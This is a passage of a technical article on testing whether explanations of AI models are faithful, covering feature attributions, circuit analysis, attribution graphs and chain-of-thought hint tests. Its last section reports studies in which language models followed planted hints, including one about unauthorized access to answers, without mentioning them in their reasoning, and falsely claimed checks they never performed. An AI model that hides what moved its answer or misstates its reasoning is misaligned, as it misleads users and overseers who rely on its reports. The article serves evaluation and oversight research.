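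Passing the randomization check is also weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. Exact Shapley values depend on the model's outputs, so they will normally change when random weights change those outputs, but an explanation that listed the same features in reverse order of importance would change just as much. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses the check on an image classifier designed to be interpretable, and concludes from the low similarity between maps before and after randomization that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The low similarity is evidence that the maps depend on the weights, but it doesn't establish that they highlight the right regions.

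### Planting a shortcut

Assessors can test an explanation against a known answer by training a network to rely on a planted shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, so that a network could identify that class without using any relevant features. To check whether a network had learned the shortcut, they added it to images from other classes. They counted the network as relying on the shortcut if its prediction switched to the target class for more than 85% of those images, and as normal if it switched for fewer than 10%.

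They then compared attribution maps on a scale of visual similarity, where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The results for the tag on hand X-rays were:

| Maps compared | Desired result | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on tagged images, and an ideal map showing only the tag | High | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
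| Shortcut network and normal network, both on untagged images | Low | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Normal network on tagged images, and the ideal map | Low | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it, only somewhat less, when the network ignored it. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could not safely conclude that anything was wrong. All the methods worked poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

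The middle row represents an engineer who does not know about the tag and has only untagged images. For two of the methods, the maps from the two networks were only weakly similar, which gave some sign of a difference. But the engineer would have no normal network for comparison and would not know what the difference meant. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion about some methods, also by comparing explanations from networks with and without a shortcut. This is a reasonable way to rank methods in a laboratory, but the engineer could not use it without a normal network.

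Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Ratings ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Among people not warned about shortcuts, the median rating for the faulty classifier was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation tested. A warning lowered the median to 2, a rejection, only for people using TCAV, which measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, affects the output. TCAV therefore depends on the user suspecting the right concept.

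A lender could run a similar test by adding a meaningless branch code to its training files, setting it to 1 mostly for people who defaulted, and training a copy of the model on them. Before testing an attribution method, the lender should confirm that changing the code changes the copy's decisions. The method should then rank the code highly for the copy and assign it almost no importance for a model trained without the pattern. Success would show that the method can detect a shortcut of this kind, but not that it would detect a subtler one.

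### Accurate predictions from meaningless concepts

Newer work uses known answers to test explanations based on concepts. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model keeps most of a trained network fixed, converts the network's internal activity into scores for concepts such as "striped" or "red", and predicts the class from those scores with a simple final step. Developers often judge the result by its accuracy. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concepts with the same number of meaningless random combinations of the internal activity, and accuracy on a standard set of photographs was similar. Enough random combinations preserve most of the information in the network, and the final step can learn to extract it.

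To see whether the concepts themselves were right, the researchers used artificial images of coloured, textured shapes, for which they knew every true concept. They compared the trained final step with a fixed rule that gives the correct class whenever the concepts are correct:

| Training of the concept scores | Concepts right | Class right, trained final step | Class right, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
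| True labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, visually different patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from the vision model CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from the vision model Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained final step hid every failure. Random label errors did little harm because they largely cancelled out, but the vision models made systematic errors, which the concept scores reproduced. The last row also shows that 85% can be a poor result, because most concepts are absent from any one image and a labeller that rarely detects a concept will usually be right.

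Schmalwasser and colleagues offer a check that needs no concept labels for the task. The assessor trains a classifier to distinguish the images used to learn the concepts from those in the task. The more easily the classifier tells them apart, the less the concepts should be trusted. In their experiments, this measure had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual errors. Their measure of systematic labelling errors seems less reliable for choosing a labeller, because Grounding DINO had a slight advantage on it but did worst under the fixed rule.

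### What an attribution cannot guarantee

Even a method that has passed all these tests may fail on another model. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit for methods that are both complete and linear, which include Shapley values and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for the reference inputs. It is linear if, whenever a model only adds up the separate effects of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own effect.

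Suppose someone sees only the attribution and must decide between two descriptions of the model near the case, such as "the score rises with utilization" and "the score falls with utilization". Specificity is the chance of being right when the first description is true, and sensitivity is the chance when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

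Tossing a coin already achieves a total of 1.

Two models that use only utilization illustrate the reason. The applicant has 60% utilization and the reference has 0%. In model A, the score rises steadily from 0 at the reference to 3 at 60%. In model B, it rises steadily from 0 to 4 at 40%, then falls steadily to 3 at 60%. Completeness requires an attribution of 3 in both models. But reducing utilization to 50% lowers the score to 2.5 in model A and raises it to 3.5 in model B. The attribution measures the effect of the whole change from 0% to 60%, while the applicant wants to know the effect of a small change from 60%.

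The theorem assumes that the feature varies over a range around the case, with some reference inputs outside the part of the range in question. It also assumes that the possible models include functions made of straight pieces, as neural networks are. The yes-or-no credit model doesn't meet the first assumption, but its Shapley values are similarly ambiguous because two other models share them.

The result concerns the worst case, and attributions might work better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets to test whether attributions showed which way a feature pushed the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

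Attributions are still reliable for a model known to be linear, and the gradient still correctly describes sufficiently small changes. Limits on a model's complexity can also help, as Günther and colleagues showed for Shapley values and shallow decision trees. Most usefully, an assessor can test a feature's effect directly by changing it and running the model again. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate, Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for how many runs are enough. In their example, it takes roughly 20,000 runs to detect, with a sensitivity above 90%, whether a 5% change in ten features can move the output by more than 1%. The same formula gives five runs for a single feature.

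### When the two sides have opposing interests

So far the assessor and the developer could have been the same person. But a bank that refuses a loan has different interests from the applicant, who may use the explanation to challenge the decision. Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable in such disputes, because the bank chooses the method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself. Each choice may be defensible, but together they let the bank pick an explanation that suits it. In a public credit dataset with 20 features, the researchers found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.

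They also argue that there is no uniquely correct explanation against which to judge the bank's. This is true of loose statements such as "income was important", but a specific claim such as "correcting the delinquency would have led to approval" is either right or wrong about the model. Testing can therefore show that a letter is false, but not that a bank always chooses the least awkward of several true explanations.

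They advise examiners who can query the model to ignore the explanations and test the decisions. To look for discrimination, an examiner could submit pairs of applications that differ only in a protected characteristic, or compare refusal rates between groups using data that the bank did not select. This is sound advice for examiners, but an applicant usually cannot query the model and has only the letter. Someone still has to check the letters, and an examiner with access could draw a random sample of them and rerun the model with the corrections they name.

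A provider can also manipulate explanations deliberately, so the examiner should choose the test cases and confirm that the tested model is the one making the decisions. Requiring the bank to fix its method, settings and reference data before it sees any applications would limit its freedom further. Bordt and colleagues wrote before the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, which obliges companies to explain the procedure "actually applied". A bank that had recorded its choices in advance could more easily show that it had complied.

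## Testing accounts of the network's internal mechanism

An examiner who has a network's weights can also trace which internal parts produced an output. An account of those parts is not necessarily faithful, even though it describes the network itself. The circuit it describes leaves out most of the network, and a label such as "detects repeated names" is only someone's summary of what a part does. These simplifications can still help people understand the network, as the ideal gas law helps them understand gases, but someone has to check what they distort.

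*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two standards for such accounts. An account is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. A table listing the score for each of the sixteen possible credit files would be behaviourally but not explanatorily faithful, because looking up a score involves no step that combines history with utilization.

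### Keeping the circuit and ablating the rest

The usual test of a circuit is to ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour survives. For a language model that chooses between a right and a wrong word, researchers often measure the difference between the two words' logits, which are the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. The circuit's faithfulness score is then

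score = 100% × (F_right − F_wrong) / (M_right − M_wrong),

where M stands for the logits of the full network and F for the logits after the ablation. A score of 100% means that the circuit reproduces the whole difference. A negative score means that it prefers the wrong word, and a score above 100% means that it prefers the right word more strongly than the network does.

Suppose a network computes the credit formula with three separate parts, one for the joint effect of history and utilization, one for delinquency and one for inquiries. For the applicant with all four factors, a circuit with the delinquency and inquiries parts keeps 5.5 of the 9.5 points, or 58%. A circuit with the delinquency and joint parts keeps 7, or 74%. These percentages are the sufficiency measure from earlier, applied to parts of the network instead of input features.

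The result depends on which behaviour the assessor measures. Any one of the three parts is enough for a refusal, so if the assessor measures the decision, a circuit with only the delinquency part gets a perfect result even though it omits the other two. The assessor can detect this omission by removing the delinquency part from both the circuit and the network. The circuit then has no parts left and approves the applicant, while the network still scores 6.5 and refuses.

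### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, applied these tests to GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. They studied unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. The model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference between the two logits was 3.56.

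Wang and colleagues' circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, units that move information from one position in a text to another. Some heads detect that John's name has occurred twice. Others use this to steer attention away from John, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, or 87% of its original value.

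A circuit could score well and still leave out relevant heads. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over their job. They therefore also required a circuit to be complete, meaning that it should keep matching the network when the same heads are removed from both. Their circuit passed this test for randomly chosen heads and for whole groups of heads with the same role. But a worst-case search found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the network, almost as large as the circuit's entire logit difference.

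A simpler circuit with no backup heads came closer to the full model on the original test, with a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.46. It did much worse when the researchers removed random heads or whole groups of heads. Comparing the two circuits only by their faithfulness scores would have favored the less complete one.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by selecting the name that occurs only once, another mention of Mary should cause errors. When they added a sentence about Mary, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. These results support the claim about repeated names with evidence that the 87% alone doesn't provide, although the researchers concede that someone could have found such sentences without the circuit.

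### How the choice of ablation changes the score

Researchers can ablate a part of the network by replacing its output with zero, its average output over many inputs, or a resampled value, which is its output on one other input.

The choice can matter even in a tiny network. Suppose the joint part of the credit model computes 4 × max(0, h + u − k), where h is 1 for a short history, u is 1 for high utilization, and k comes from a unit that outputs 1 for every applicant. Suppose also that 40% of applicants have high utilization. For an applicant whose only problem is the combination, the table shows what happens if a proposed circuit leaves out one unit.

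| Unit left out | Replaced with zero | Replaced with the average | Replaced with a resampled value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unit that always outputs 1 | 8 (200%) | 4 (100%) | 4 (100%) |
| The unit for high utilization | 0 (0%) | 1.6 (40%) | 4 or 0 (100% or 0%) |

Replacing a unit's output with an average or resampled value removes only what varies between inputs. This doesn't change the constant unit's output, so the unit looks unnecessary. That is reasonable when explaining how the network tells applicants apart, but not when explaining how it computes the score. Without the constant, an applicant with a short history and low utilization would score 4 instead of 0.

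Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the indirect-object circuit with different ablation methods. Scores were lower when they replaced activations with resampled values than when they used averages, and much higher when they ablated connections between heads instead of whole heads. Wang and colleagues had specified which connections mattered and at which words, but when Miller and colleagues tested exactly those connections, the median score was well over 100%. They also compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found no two the same.

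Scores also varied with the input. They were higher for sentences that mentioned the repeated name first ("John and Mary") than for those that mentioned it second. The circuit matched the model well on average but not on many individual sentences, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. Scores can get this large because the formula divides by the full network's logit difference, which can be close to zero.

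A circuit's score also depends on how researchers calculate the average. Suppose the network's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the network's gives 89%. Averaging the two sentences' separate scores, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues found that averaging the separate scores gave substantially higher results.

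The 87% figure is therefore correct for the test Wang and colleagues ran, but it is not a fixed property of the circuit. A report of such a score should state the replacement values, the inputs and the averaging method, and include the worst cases. Miller and colleagues add that the test should match the claim, so researchers who specify a circuit as a set of connections should ablate connections.

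### Networks built to contain a known algorithm

Nobody knows the true circuit in GPT-2, so researchers also test their methods on networks whose algorithm they chose. A tool called Tracr converts a short program into the weights of a small network, without training. One such network reads a string and outputs, at each position, the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x.

Earlier researchers had tested three automatic circuit-finding methods on two Tracr networks, and none fully recovered what the researchers took to be the true circuits. Miller and colleagues traced the problem to these reference circuits. In the network that counts x's, one disputed connection carries only information about each character's position. Positions are the same for every input, so replacing the connection's value with one resampled from another input preserves this information, while replacing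 it with zero destroys it. The reference circuit included the connection because it was based on replacement with zeros, but the search methods used resampled values or an approximation to them.

When Miller and colleagues corrected the answer key and made all three methods search for connections, every method recovered the circuits perfectly. So even researchers who know the whole program have to specify the ablation before they can say which circuit is correct. The results are encouraging, but these networks are tiny and were never trained, so the results are weak evidence about a network like GPT-2, in which several heads can do the same job.

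### Checking what a part does

Ablation can show that a part of a network matters without showing that the part is labelled correctly. To check the label, causal abstraction tests whether changing the part has the effect that a higher-level account predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a common language for research on neural networks, partly to guard against "just-so" stories unrelated to a network's internal workings.

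Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate the idea with a task about two pairs of items. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. According to the account under test, the network decides whether the first pair matches, decides whether the second pair matches, and compares the two results. In a small network that they describe, two units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are the first two items. Both units output zero only if these items are the same. The test goes as follows:

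1. Run the network on an input where both pairs match, such as 5, 5, 3, 3. The answer is "yes".
2. Run it on an input where the first pair differs, such as 5, 2, 3, 3, and record the outputs of the two units, which are 3 and 0.
3. Run the first input again, but replace the outputs of the two units with 3 and 0.
4. Check the answer. If the units represent whether the first pair matches, it should change to "no".

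Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs and report how often the network's answer agrees with the prediction, a figure called interchange intervention accuracy.

In trained networks, the relevant information is usually spread over many units. Geiger and colleagues report that researchers could not find a group of units with this role in a network trained on the same task. They succeeded after rotating the layer's values, which means treating certain weighted sums of units as the parts. The rotation is a linear mapping between the network and the account, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows far more complicated mappings.

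### When almost any algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test can be uninformative if the mapping between algorithm and network can be arbitrarily complicated. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves the task, under a few conditions. The network must be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps, and each layer must preserve all the information about the input and be able to lead to every possible output. The set of possible inputs must also be countable, as it is for text. Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable, though not always strictly true.

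A sufficiently flexible mapping can itself perform the computation that the account attributes to the network. Roughly, it can recover the whole input from a layer, compute the algorithm's steps, and then set internal values that make the network give the required answer.

To see whether this happens in practice, Sutter and colleagues compared trained networks with randomly initialized ones, much as the weight-randomization check does for attributions. They tested Pythia language models of several sizes on the indirect-object task. The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and then chooses one. With a flexible mapping, it matched randomly initialized models of every size perfectly, even though they had learned nothing. In the largest model tested, with 410 million parameters, the match was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after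 about 3,000 steps.

Linear mappings were more informative. Their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own performance and was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model. This seems to favour linear mappings, but Sutter and colleagues could not formally justify preferring them. Linear mappings were sometimes more accurate than the model, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. Some small networks also store information in non-linear ways, which a linear mapping could miss.

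Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They are even willing to say that a network implements every algorithm that can be mapped onto it, because each mapping gives researchers a way to control the network. But they argue that only some of these mappings provide good explanations. People want to predict what a network will do on untried inputs, and a contrived mapping is unlikely to help them do so. Geiger and colleagues cite a study that used linear mappings to predict how models would handle variants of a task. For example, if a model checks whether a price lies between two limits, it should use the same steps for Canadian dollars and Turkish lira.

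Sutter and colleagues' experiments support this reply. Their flexible mappings worked on new examples of the same kind, but accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. An assessor should therefore test a mapping on inputs that differ in some important way from those used to find it, though how different they need to be is still a matter of judgment. A failure would not prove that the network lacks the algorithm, since a better mapping might succeed. It is also sensible to choose the type of mapping in advance and to run the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the network. If the copy scores as well as the trained network, the score is not evidence of anything that training produced.

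Labelled parts need a similar baseline. Wang and colleagues checked their name mover heads by calculating what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Comparing prediction accuracy alone would not be enough, since random combinations did about as well as real concepts in experiments by Schmalwasser and colleagues. An assessor could instead change the labelled feature and several random features by the same amount, and check whether only the labelled one has the predicted effect.

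### Attribution graphs

Wang and colleagues needed many separate experiments to explain one behaviour. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, introduced a more general method. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps by which a language model arrived at one word or part of a word for one prompt.

1. Train a more readable substitute for the model's layers of simple units. The substitute, called a cross-layer transcoder, reproduces the layers' outputs with millions of features, only a few of which are active at once. People label the features by looking at the texts that activate them.
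2. Run the original model on the prompt and keep its attention patterns fixed.
3. Wherever the features fail to reproduce a layer's output, add an error term to make up the difference.
4. Draw the words, active features and error terms as points in a graph, with arrows showing how much each contributes to the next. Then remove the points and arrows that matter least.

A replacement model is the original model with its layers swapped for the substitute. Without the error terms and fixed attention, Ameisen and colleagues' best replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next word or word fragment as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. They had excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were easy for it.

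With the corrections, the replacement matches the original exactly on the chosen prompt. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this match is guaranteed, because the error terms absorb whatever the features miss. An exact match is therefore weak evidence. In the credit model, for example, the weighted sum fitted earlier to history and utilization gives 3 for an applicant who scores 4, and an error term of 1 makes the match exact. If the applicant then corrects the history, the weighted sum with the same error term predicts 2, but the model gives 0.

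Ameisen and colleagues checked their graphs by changing features in the original model. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and the graph showed separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95. It kept the 9 from the size path, and the 8 is the last digit of 9 plus 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The experiment supports the two paths but not every detail of this explanation.

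These checks were fairly lenient because the researchers usually changed whole groups of features and chose the layers where the change had the largest effect. In broader tests, a feature's influence in the graph predicted the effect of ablating it better than simpler measures, such as how active the feature was. The replacement model and the original still responded similarly one layer after a change, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

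### How much the graphs capture

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much a graph depends on error terms. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that they can trace back to the words of the prompt. The completeness score is the share of important points' direct input that comes from words or features instead of errors, so influence that can be traced only part of the way still counts. Suppose a graph is a chain of three steps, and each step gets 20% of its input from an error term. Its completeness score is 0.8, but its replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. In one of their example graphs, the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61.

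The diagrams that people read capture less than this. Removing minor points typically leaves a tenth of the points and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then simplify further by hand, and Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour those final diagrams cover. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* mentions a case where the circuits that researchers actually interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) fairly describes the graphs as only partly revealing a model's steps.

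The method fails on some prompts. When a model chose option B in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer to the letter B in the question. It did not show how the model identified B as correct, because that step depended on attention, which the method holds fixed. A November 2026 account of the method by Barez and colleagues still describes attention as fixed. In the graph for a disguised malware request, nearly all the points on the words of the request were error terms.

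Other work in 2026 reports higher scores. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open-source library for building these graphs, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of 0.95 for two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched the original's most likely next token 98.7% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable with the 50% that Ameisen and colleagues found, because they used different models and prompts and left out the easy cases.

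*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) adds that the replacement score, despite its name, measures how well the features reproduce the layers' outputs. To find out whether the replacement could stand in for the model, researchers need to compare the final predictions of the two. The paper also found that many of the features are "neurons in disguise", which largely correspond to single units already in the network. This makes it less clear how much the replacement adds to a study of the original units, although Ameisen and colleagues found that their features did better than raw units on their own measures.

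A replacement model can also go out of date. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited one fact in a network's weights and kept the old replacement. On prompts about that fact, the replacement score fell by about 0.3, but completeness fell by only about 0.06, because the error terms made up for what the features no longer captured. Neither score changed much on prompts about other facts. Training the replacement further on general text did not solve the problem. An assessor who checked only completeness, or only prompts unrelated to the edited fact, could easily miss that the graphs no longer described the network.

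## Testing whether written reasoning names what moved the answer

Most people who use a language model will never see an attribution graph, but they can read what the model writes about its own answer. It may write this before the answer, as a chain of thought, or afterward, when a user asks for a justification. A language model generates text piece by piece, using everything it has written so far as input, so a chain of thought can hold intermediate results that the model needs. A justification written after the answer cannot have contributed to it. The justification may still be correct, but the model could write the same words even if it had reached the answer another way.

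An assessor can delete a step from a chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. This test does not work on a justification written after the answer, because the answer is already fixed. With either kind of text, the assessor can change the question and check whether the text reports how that change affected the answer.

A model can write a chain of thought before its answer without using it to reach that answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) distinguishes two routes from a question to an answer, one through the written reasoning and one that bypasses it. A model can use both at once, and a reader can't tell from the text which route influenced the answer more.

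### Adding a hint to the question

The best-known test plants a cause and checks whether the text reports it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep only the cases where the answer changes to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning names the hint.

In 2025 Anthropic applied this to its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, two reasoning models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Some hints were claims that a Stanford professor favoured an option, and others were answers hidden in what looked like the question's metadata. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and R1 did so 39% of the time. For a more worrying group of hints, including a statement that the model had gained unauthorized access to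 the answer, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19%. The reasoning that left out the hint was on average substantially longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

The researchers rewarded an earlier version of Claude for solving hard mathematics and coding problems, hoping it would rely more on its written steps. The model mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a further experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings their reasoning mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases.

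Newer models do better on a similar test, though how much better is unclear. In *Lie to Me* (March 2026), Young tested 12 reasoning models with public weights, several of them released in late 2025 or early 2026. Each model was given 498 questions with six types of hint, all pointing to wrong answers, and in 10,276 cases the answer followed the hint. The share of these cases in which a model's reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with the model's size.

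R1's acknowledgment rate was 39% in one study and 74.8% in the other. Young suggests three reasons for the difference: the 2026 hints were more explicit, DeepSeek may have updated the model, and the two studies may have judged acknowledgment differently. Young's comparison of two scoring methods shows that how acknowledgment is judged can make a large difference by itself. One method accepted any text containing certain keywords and sent the rest to a panel of three language models. The other asked a single model, Claude Sonnet 4, whether the reasoning actually depended on the hint.

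| Hint | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Metadata lists this option as the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 88.4% | 79.4% |

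Nearly every text that followed the professor's advice mentions the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 judged that only about half of those texts relied on the advice. A text can mention the professor's view, say that the answer will be worked out independently, and then argue for the professor's option anyway. The keyword method would count this as an acknowledgment, although a reader would conclude that the hint had not mattered. The choice of method also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first with keywords and the panel, at 98.9%, and seventh with Claude Sonnet 4, at 68.3%.

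Which text the user sees also matters. Many reasoning models produce a long working text and then a short reply, and some products show only the reply. Using keywords alone, Young found an acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of the working texts but only 28.6% of the replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, though a short reply would leave out most of the working anyway. Whatever the reason for the omission, a user who relies on the reply doesn't learn about the hint.

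A model may change its answer for reasons other than the hint, because many models give different answers when someone repeats a question. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers switch to the hinted option, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 60 of these, or 30%. The assessor then repeats the original questions without hints, and 40 answers switch to the options the hints had suggested. Perhaps 40 of the 200 switches, then, would have happened without the hint, and the reasoning in those cases correctly left it out. If none of the 60 mentions came from those cases, the rate among the other 160 is 37.5%. Young reduced this problem by turning off the random variation in the models' output.

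With that precaution, if the text doesn't mention the sentence the assessor planted, it has omitted something that changed the answer. A mention shows only that the text included this one conspicuous sentence. The same model's reasoning may still omit an influence that is harder to put into words, such as a slight preference for the first option in a list.

### Omission and misstatement

Written reasoning that leaves out a cause is incomplete, but what it does say may be true. Suppose a lender asks a language model to assess applications, and the model follows the credit formula but adds 1 to the score if a note in the file says that the branch manager expects a refusal. The cutoff is 3.5, and an applicant with a delinquency and the note scores 4, so the model refuses. If the reasoning mentions only the delinquency, it omits the note, but the delinquency did count toward the score.

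Now suppose the note adds 4, and another applicant has a clean record. The model refuses because of the note alone, but its reasoning attributes the refusal to two recent changes of address, which the formula ignores. The hint test gives the same result for both applicants, because removing the note reverses the decision and the reasoning doesn't mention the note. Removing the stated reason distinguishes the two cases. The first applicant scores 1 without the delinquency and gets the loan, while the second still scores 4 without the changes of address and is refused.

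Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers have confused incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. A few sentences can't capture everything in a computation spread over a whole network, so a chain of thought may leave out the hint only because it is compressed. The two researchers took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and replaced the entire text with three dots. In one setting, this changed the answer in as many as 72% of cases, so the model had been relying on the text even though it never mentioned the hint. With other hints, the answer hardly ever changed.

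They then separated the two routes that a hint can take. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer, x the question, x′ the question with the hint, r the reasoning that the model writes for x, and r′ the reasoning that it writes for x′. Then

direct effect = p(x′, r) − p(x, r),

indirect effect = p(x, r′) − p(x, r).

To measure the direct effect, the assessor adds the hint but forces the model to use its original reasoning. To measure the indirect effect, the assessor removes the hint but keeps the reasoning that the model wrote with the hint present. If p(x, r) is 10%, p(x′, r) is 30% and p(x, r′) is 60%, the direct effect is 20 percentage points and the indirect effect is 50. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero in every combination of the three smaller models and three tasks, even though none of the reasoning mentioned the hint. With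 the metadata hint, which gives the answer away, the direct effect was usually larger.

An indirect effect shows that the reasoning helped produce the answer, but the reasoning may still be a poor explanation of it. Anthropic describes a model that is asked which of four things increases cancer risk, notices a hint that the answer is fish, and writes a long argument that fish increases the risk. That argument would probably push the model towards fish even without the hint, but a reader would not learn from it why the model argued for fish.

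Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains of thought for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k samples mentions the hint. For one small model, Gemma-3-4B, and the professor hint, this chance was close to 0.9 with 16 samples. They take the increase with k as a sign that a single text is merely incomplete, but the measure rises with k whenever any mention is possible. If each text had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89, yet a user normally gets only one text. The language model used to detect mentions found only 31% of the texts that contained one. Zaman and Srivastava repeated their other tests using only texts with no hint-related words, and those results held up.

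Written reasoning sometimes misstates how a model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a mathematics competition, where the problem was to find the whole numbers n for which an equation has solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its extended thinking mode, tried one set of values for n = 2, found that it failed, and wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The text contains no such examination. The final answer was correct, so someone who checked only the answer would have missed the false claim.

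### Asking the question both ways round

In their main test, which uses no hint, Arcuschin and colleagues asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?", with variants comparing things such as places, books and film release dates. If the two values differ, giving the same answer to both questions is a contradiction. They built 4,834 pairs of questions and collected ten answers to each question from each of 15 models.

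One pair of questions put to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was about the Ajay River in India and Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, the model wrote that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered "no". When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and incorrectly answered "no" again. Each explanation seems reasonable by itself. In 200 tries at each question, the model answered "no" to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time.

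Since any model makes some mistakes, the researchers flagged a pair only if it met three conditions:

- The share of correct answers differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions. For the river and the salt flat, it was 99% against 37%.
- Across all questions of the same type, the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 percentage points.
- The question with more errors was the one where this leaning would produce the wrong answer.

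| Model | Share of pairs flagged |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking | 1.84% |
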